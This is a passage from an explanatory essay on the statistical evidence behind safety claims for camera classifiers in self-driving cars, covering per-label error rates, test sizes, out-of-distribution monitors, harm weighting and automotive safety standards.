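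The paper's other evidence about shared training is weaker. Manrique and colleagues grouped the models by how often they gave the same answer, and the groups matched accuracy more closely than developer. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. But this measure of agreement includes correct answers, and two models with accuracies of 90.5% and 86.9% must agree on at least 77% of the questions. Accurate models would therefore tend to be grouped together even if their errors were unrelated.

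Kim and colleagues give more convincing evidence that developer and architecture have an effect, because they use only joint errors and far more models. But the effect is small compared with the 30-point gap between the average agreement on HuggingFace and the random baseline. The rest of the gap could come from tempting wrong options, or from training data that nearly all the models share. Tieman and Markou's baseline can't distinguish these two causes, because a mistake that all 38 models learned from the same websites would raise $\bar{h}$ and drop out of the score. Human answers to the same questions would help, because if models often choose a wrong option that people rarely choose, the cause is more likely to be something the models have in common.

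Developers can test the two explanations directly with image classifiers. They could train some copies of B on the same images from different random starts and other copies on images from different cities, then compare how often pairs in each group give the same pedestrians the same wrong label. If agreement falls when the training images differ, shared data caused part of it. If agreement stays the same, the pictures themselves probably look like empty road, and a sensor that doesn't depend on light, such as radar, would be a better backup than another classifier for the same camera.

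## What these measurements can support in a safety claim

Suppose B's developers want to claim that B rarely labels a pedestrian "empty road". The confusion matrix shows that B makes this mistake on 4% of pedestrians. If they knew only that B mislabels 5% of pedestrians, they could claim only that the rate is at most 5%, because all of those errors might be "empty road". Assuming that the errors were spread evenly over the four wrong labels would give 1.25%, less than a third of the measured rate. If they knew only that B's overall accuracy is 95%, they could claim only that the rate is at most 25%, because all 250 errors might be pedestrians labelled "empty road".

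### How many tests a claim needs

The 4% is an estimate from 40 mistakes in 1,000 images. At 95% confidence, the real rate could be as high as about 5.2%. A made the same mistake 12 times, so its upper limit, at the same confidence, is about 1.9%.

A safety claim usually needs a much lower rate, and then the test may contain no such mistake at all. If the real rate is $p$ and the test images are independent, the chance of seeing no mistakes in $n$ pedestrians is $(1-p)^n$. We can reject any rate for which this chance is below 5%, so the upper limit is the solution of

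$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

To support a claim that a classifier labels fewer than 1 in 10,000 pedestrians "empty road", a test would need 30,000 pedestrians with no such errors. With one such error, the test would need about 47,000 pedestrians, and with two, about 63,000.

To be likely to pass such a test, a classifier has to be much better than the claim requires. A classifier that makes the mistake on 1 in 43,000 pedestrians has only an even chance of classifying 30,000 without making it. For a 95% chance of passing, it would have to make the mistake on only about 1 in 585,000.

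The calculation gives too low a limit if the images come from video. Suppose the 30,000 images show only 300 pedestrians, with 100 frames of each, and the classifier gives every frame of the same pedestrian the same label. The test is then equivalent to one with 300 independent images, and the limit is 1%. If the developers look at all four wrong labels and report whichever one never occurred, the Bonferroni correction also raises the limit from $3/n$ to $4.4/n$.

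### Adding unfamiliar inputs

These tests cover only familiar pedestrians. For the road as a whole, we also want to know how often the system overlooks something it was never trained on. A simple formula for the share of all images on which it wrongly reports an empty road is

$$R = f\,a\,r + u\,m\,e.$$

Here $f$ is the share of images that are in-distribution, $a$ is the share of in-distribution images that show a pedestrian, and $r$ is the rate at which the classifier labels pedestrians "empty road". $u$ is the share of images that are OOD, $m$ is the share of OOD images that the monitor misses, and $e$ is the share of OOD images that the classifier labels "empty road".

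Suppose 99% of B's images are in-distribution, 10% of these show a pedestrian, and the monitor misses 30% of OOD images. If B labels all OOD images as it labels animals, then

$$R = 0.99 \times 0.10 \times 0.04 + 0.01 \times 0.30 \times 0.70 = 0.40\% + 0.21\% = 0.61\%.$$

OOD images make up 1% of the total but contribute about a third of the risk. With the same monitor, A's risk would be 0.18%.

Multiplying $m$ by $e$ assumes that the monitor is equally likely to miss an OOD image whatever label B gives it. In the earlier example with a confidence threshold, "empty road" made up 70% of all labels for animals but 86% of those that got past the threshold. Using 86% raises the OOD part from 0.21% to 0.26%. The OOD part would be 0.30% if B labelled every missed image "empty road", and zero if it labelled none of them that way. It is therefore better to measure the share of OOD images that B labels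 "empty road" *and* the monitor misses than to multiply two separate results.

The formula also assumes that the monitor catches no mistakes on familiar pedestrians, and it leaves out cyclists, vehicles and signs. It treats all OOD images as novel-class inputs. Shifted inputs need a separate term, because "empty road" is the correct label for an empty road in fog. The OOD share may also change. If it rose from 1% to 5% after the car moved to another country, the total risk would rise to 1.43%, even if B and its monitor worked as before.

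### Which errors a monitor leaves behind

Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli (2023), in *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers*, describe a monitor as a way to turn wrong labels into omissions, which the rest of the system can handle more easily. If a classifier has an error rate $\varepsilon$ and the monitor withholds wrong labels on a share $\phi_m$ of all inputs, the remaining error rate is

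$$\varepsilon_w = \varepsilon - \phi_m.$$

The monitor also withholds some correct labels, which makes the system less useful. Zoppi and colleagues built a program that combines several measures of uncertainty. They report that it detected a large fraction of errors in general and every error in some cases.

However, $\varepsilon_w$ covers all wrong labels together. Suppose B hesitates when it confuses a pedestrian with a cyclist, vehicle or sign but is usually confident when it answers "empty road". A monitor that relies on confidence might then have this effect on 1,000 pedestrians:

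| Errors on pedestrians | C | V | S | E | Total | "Empty road" share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the monitor | 4 | 3 | 3 | 40 | 50 | 80% |
| Caught by the monitor | 3 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 18 | 56% |
| Left over | 1 | 1 | 0 | 30 | 32 | 94% |

The monitor catches 36% of all errors, which lowers the error rate from 5% to 3.2%. It catches only 25% of the dangerous errors, so the rate of wrong "empty road" labels falls from 4% to 3%.

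Experiments with real classifiers show that abstention can work this unevenly. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, let networks abstain when their confidence was low, on five datasets where a misleading clue often goes with the right answer. Average accuracy on the remaining inputs rose on all five, but accuracy for the worst group rose less or fell. On photographs of celebrities sorted by hair colour, the network was more likely to be wrong about that group when its confidence was higher. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half of the inputs raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. The worst group's error rate therefore went from 1.5 times the other group's to 5 times.

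Four of the five tasks had only two labels, and each group combined a true label with a clue, so every error within a group in those tasks gives the same wrong label. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs in X-rays. Patients with this condition often have a chest tube, so networks learn to rely on the tube and miss the illness in patients without one, who may not have been treated yet. As the network abstained more often, accuracy on the worst group in this dataset sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell.

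Jones and colleagues found that abstention helped all groups when they first trained the network to be about equally accurate on each. That training requires knowing the groups, but B's developers may not know in advance which pedestrians it will overlook.

A classifier can also abstain mainly on one group. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that uncertainty is often concentrated in under-represented groups, so those people would receive a prediction less often. The same system can also be confidently wrong about them. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) separates several reasons why abstaining classifiers fall short of the ideal, including noisy data, small samples and changes after deployment. Another is ranking error, the problem in the table above, where the monitor marks the wrong images as doubtful.

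A monitor that detects only unfamiliar inputs has a different weakness, because it can miss errors on familiar inputs and reject correct labels on unfamiliar ones. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) simulated a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one. The study paired each of three image datasets with nine OOD sets and tested two networks. On novel-class sets, the detector usually missed more than 7% of the errors, all on familiar images. On shifted images, it rejected many correct labels. For example, at one level of added brightness, a network labelled over 80% of the images correctly, but the detector rejected them all.

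The 7% depends heavily on how many OOD images a test includes. On B's 5,000 test images and 1,000 animal images, a perfect OOD detector would miss 250 of the 1,250 errors, or 20%. If only 1% of the images on the road are OOD, it would miss 83% of the errors. In the risk formula, a perfect detector would reduce $m$ to zero but lower the risk only from 0.61% to 0.40%.

Guérin and colleagues, like Jaeger and colleagues, argue that developers should test monitors on the wrong labels they catch. They also suggest excluding misclassified images from the examples of normal inputs used to train the monitor. In a trial with one simple monitor, this raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with the same precision. For a claim about pedestrians, we should also report the share caught for each wrong label.

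Li and colleagues use one score for familiarity and another for trust in the label. They found that adding a second score helped little when the unfamiliar images resembled the training data. On a 100-class dataset, the best combination raised F1 from 67.4 to 67.7 for similar images and from 57.0 to 59.2 for very different ones. Training the network differently, without the extra score, raised F1 to 70.7 and 61.4. They calculated F1 using the best thresholds for each test set, so real systems would probably do somewhat worse.

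### Weighting mistakes by harm

To compare A and B on safety, we need to say how bad each mistake is. If $c_{ij}$ is the harm of labelling class $i$ as $j$, the average harm per image of class $i$ is

$$H_i = \sum_{j \neq i} p(j \mid i)\,c_{ij}.$$

Suppose that labelling a pedestrian "cyclist" or "vehicle" has a weight of 1, because the car still slows down, while "sign" has a weight of 20 and "empty road" 100. We can use the same weights for cyclists, with 1 for "pedestrian":

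| Average harm per image | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| B | 4.07 | 1.08 |
| All errors go to the other of these two classes | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The classifier in the last row makes 50 mistakes per thousand images, like the others, and its errors are completely concentrated. But its average harm is about 29 times lower than A's, because it confuses only pedestrians and cyclists with each other. If every mistake had a weight of 1, average harm would equal the ordinary error rate, which is 0.05 for all three classifiers.

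The weights are a matter of judgement, and developers could choose ones that favour their product, so it helps to check how much the conclusion depends on them. With the other weights unchanged, B remains worse than A on pedestrians for any "empty road" weight above about 7.

When there are too many labels to weight every pair by hand, a class hierarchy can provide the weights, so that confusing more distant classes counts as a worse mistake. Manning, Pless and Szajnfarber tried this in *How wrong is wrong?* with photographs of 120 dog breeds, using the genetic distance between breeds. ResNet18, a smaller network, was 76.1% accurate, and its errors had an average distance of 0.431 on a normalised scale. The deeper ResNet50 was 89.4% accurate, with an average distance of 0.390. The difference in distance is statistically significant but only about a quarter of the standard deviation. Some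 of it may come from the images, since the errors that remain in a more accurate network are probably mostly between breeds that look alike.

Manning and colleagues point out that some distantly related breeds look very similar, so their method penalises understandable mistakes. When they also used the distances in training, the average distance fell only from 0.3067 to 0.3057, and accuracy fell by 3%.

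For a road camera, the bigger problem is that the distance between two labels in a hierarchy is the same whichever label is correct. Labelling a pedestrian "empty road" can kill someone, while labelling an empty road "pedestrian" usually causes needless braking. A table of harms can give these two mistakes different weights.

Concentrated errors are also easier to catch if we know which wrong label is most common. If the car checked every "empty road" label with a different kind of sensor, such as radar, it could in principle catch half of B's errors by checking 21.5% of the test images. The same check would catch only 48 of A's 250 errors. Checking B's "empty road" labels would also cover the 700 animals that B gives that label.

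A cautious default can also be safer than an even spread. If a classifier labelled all unfamiliar inputs "pedestrian", the OOD part of the risk formula would be zero, while A would still label 20% of animals "empty road". (Developers can also make abstention the default through the choice of training loss.) However, the "pedestrian" default would cause unnecessary braking. With 1% OOD images and a monitor that misses 30% of them, the car would brake for 3 in every 1,000 images, including some of steam and plastic bags. Drivers might switch such a system off, and sudden braking is dangerous on a motorway, so we would need to give false alarms a weight too.

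### Random and systematic failure

Safety engineers distinguish "random" failures, which come from physical wear, from "systematic" failures, which come from design faults and recur under the same conditions. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for cars, covers systematic faults and random hardware faults.

Wrong labels are hard to categorize as either stochastic or deterministic. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aviation, rail and car industries, describes machine learning as fundamentally stochastic and conventional software as essentially deterministic. But once trained, an ordinary classifier gives the same image the same label every time, so the uncertainty is mostly about which images the camera will receive.

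Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, gives a more useful description. The trained model has insufficiencies, perhaps because of gaps in its training data, and certain inputs, called triggering conditions, expose them. Darkness may be a triggering condition for B. B's mistakes therefore have a systematic cause, even though nobody can predict when the next one will happen.

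We can still give systematic mistakes a rate, but it applies only to a particular mix of conditions. B labels 2.5% of day pedestrians and 5% of night pedestrians "empty road". The average is 4% because 60% of the pedestrian test images show a road at night. Reliability engineers call the mix of conditions in actual use the operational profile. If $o_k$ is the share of pedestrians that the car meets under condition $k$, the rate in use is

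$$r = \sum_k o_k\,r_k.$$

A car that meets 90% of its pedestrians by day would have a rate of 2.75%, and a van that delivers only at night would have a rate of 5%.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) estimates the probability that a classifier mislabels a random input from its operational profile. The method combines the profile with evidence on how often small changes to an input alter the label. It was tried on simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle. The estimate covers all wrong labels together, so a safety claim about how often the classifier wrongly outputs "empty road" would need the same calculation for that label alone.

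Dong and colleagues also distinguish this kind of assessment from tests designed to find as many errors as possible. Searching for difficult images is a good way to discover triggering conditions, but the share of errors among those images is not the error rate on the road.

An average error rate also doesn't show whether mistakes come in runs. Suppose a car brakes if B recognises a pedestrian in at least one of five frames. B would miss about 1 in 3.2 million pedestrians if its errors were independent from frame to frame, but 1 in 20 if every frame of a pedestrian received the same label. Burton therefore suggests that safety requirements can limit the number of successive errors as well as the average rate. He also mentions requiring errors to be spread equally across input classes, but B could meet that requirement and still label every misclassified pedestrian "empty road".

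### From wrong labels to the car's behaviour

Weights are a rough substitute for knowing what the car will do. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, calculate this from the confusion matrix. In their example, a car approaches a pavement that holds a pedestrian, some other object, or nothing. At each step, the classifier returns a label and the car responds to it. It prepares to stop for a pedestrian, slows to a crawl for an object, and speeds up if the pavement is empty. The probability of moving from state $s_1$ to state $s_2$ is

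$$\Pr(s_1, s_2) = \sum_{y \in O(s_1, s_2)} p(y \mid x),$$

where $x$ is what is really on the pavement and $O(s_1, s_2)$ is the set of labels that make the car move from $s_1$ to $s_2$. These probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. A standard program can then calculate how likely the car is to stop where it should.

Their classifier labels a pedestrian correctly 10 times out of 15, "object" twice and "empty" three times. A car that starts at the top speed of 10 has just enough room to stop. By their reasoning, it must see a pedestrian or an object in each of nine steps and then recognise the pedestrian in the last one, with a probability of $(12/15)^9 \times 10/15$, or about 9%. The table applies the same reasoning to classifiers that are equally accurate on pedestrians but make different mistakes:

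| Correct | "Object" | "Empty" | Chance of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 15 | 5 | 0 | 67% |
| 10 of 15 | 2 | 3 | 9% |
| 10 of 15 | 0 | 5 | 2% |

The wrong label "object" does no harm in the first nine steps because it also slows the car down. The chance that the car stops therefore depends heavily on which mistakes the classifier makes, and its accuracy doesn't show this.

Badithela and colleagues also varied the precision and recall of the pedestrian label (recall is the share of pedestrians that the classifier finds). No setting was best for every requirement. With higher recall and lower precision, the car stopped for pedestrians more often but also stopped more often when there were none.

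The model draws a new label at every step, as if the errors were independent. If the classifier gave the same pedestrian the same label in all ten steps, the chance of stopping would be 67% in every row. Compared with repeated labels, independent errors make this car look less safe and the car that needs only one correct frame look much safer. Developers should therefore estimate the confusion matrix from whole approaches to a pedestrian, not just from separate images.

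Later work deals with some of the other limitations. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) also estimates label probabilities from a confusion matrix and accounts for the uncertainty in those estimates, but it assumes that the distribution of inputs stays the same. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) builds a separate model of the classifier for each environmental condition, so B could have one matrix for day and another for night. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) adds a step that checks whether the safety guarantee still holds where the system will be used.

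*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that updates its risk estimate while the car is driving. In a simulated convoy, a classifier reads traffic signs and a monitor tests whether each image resembles the training data. A Bayesian network, which combines uncertain evidence, receives the label, the monitor's result, the car's speed and its distance from the car ahead. If the image seems unfamiliar, the car switches to a simpler driving mode. The system uses the label itself as the assumed speed limit. It could also trust some labels less than others, for instance by requiring more evidence to accept a higher limit than to accept a lower one.

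### What the standards ask for

Car makers follow several standards that bear on such claims. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera failing to recognise a pedestrian in poor light. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles, and UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products. According to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026), ISO 21448 doesn't explicitly mention deep neural networks. ISO/PAS 8800 gives the most detailed guidance on them and recommends measures such as redundancy and robustness testing. UL 4600 identifies problems such as vulnerability to manipulated inputs and requires rigorous justification of safety claims. The paper concludes that the standards don't fully cover the limitations of neural networks.

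None of these descriptions includes a fixed limit for a particular wrong label, but developers can derive one. Burton explains that ISO 21448 requires a quantitative acceptance criterion for each safety goal, which developers can then divide among parts of the system. They could derive a maximum rate for "pedestrian labelled as empty road" from the goal of not hitting pedestrians, and limits on other mistakes from goals such as avoiding needless emergency stops. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) reports that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends deriving safety requirements from sources including a definition of the possible inputs, a safety analysis, and weaknesses found during operation. A confusion matrix would be useful in the safety analysis because it shows which mistakes already occur.

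Someone still has to choose the acceptable error rate. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that developers have already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. It argues that developers have no such translation for cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. Methods like the one from Badithela and colleagues could help with this translation, because they connect a wrong label with the chance that the car fails to stop.

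The standards also allow different ways of measuring a monitor. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), which proposes its own monitor, explains that ISO 26262 requires independent safety mechanisms with sufficient diagnostic coverage, meaning that they detect enough of the failures. The monitor in the earlier table has a coverage of 36% for all errors on pedestrians, but 25% for errors that label a pedestrian "empty road". A safety case should use the 25% figure for a claim about overlooked pedestrians.

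### Inputs that nobody thought to test

No test set represents all OOD inputs, which is the main objection to any claim about them. B labels animals and debris very differently, and it could label inputs from a third source differently again. Guérin and colleagues argue that every OOD test set involves subjective choices about what counts as unfamiliar. Burton adds that nobody can fully know the distribution of inputs for something as complex as driving, so any measured failure rate is an approximation.

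In a small experiment, Li and colleagues chose their two thresholds using photographs of animals and vehicles as the unfamiliar images, then tested them on handwritten digits. The F1 score was 26.0, compared with 31.9 for the best thresholds on the digits. The monitor's miss rate in the risk formula could also change from one kind of unfamiliar object to another.

The objection is convincing against precise estimates, but much less so against other uses of OOD tests. A single source can refute a claim. If the developers say that B rarely reports an empty road when something unfamiliar is in the way, the results on the 700 animals refute this, however unrepresentative those animals are. A good result would support only a claim about the kinds of object in the test.

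We can also replace the doubtful numbers with their worst values. If B labelled every unfamiliar object "empty road", the total risk would be 0.70% instead of 0.61%. If the monitor also missed all of them, the risk would be 1.4%. Calculating this upper limit requires an estimate of how common unfamiliar objects are, but no OOD test set. The limit is far too high to support a claim of 1 in 10,000.

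It is better to sample images at random from real driving and have people check the classifier's labels. Such a sample contains unfamiliar objects in roughly the proportion they occur on the road, including kinds nobody anticipated. If a classifier gave no wrong "empty road" labels on 30,000 independent images, its rate of such mistakes from all causes would be below 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. B would clearly fail, with about 180 such mistakes from pedestrians and unfamiliar objects alone.

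This works only while driving conditions stay the same, and it can miss rare objects. An object that appears in 1 of every 100,000 images has a 74% chance of not being in the sample. A fleet that records a billion images would still record that object about 10,000 times, so the developers would need to keep checking "empty road" labels after the cars are on the road.
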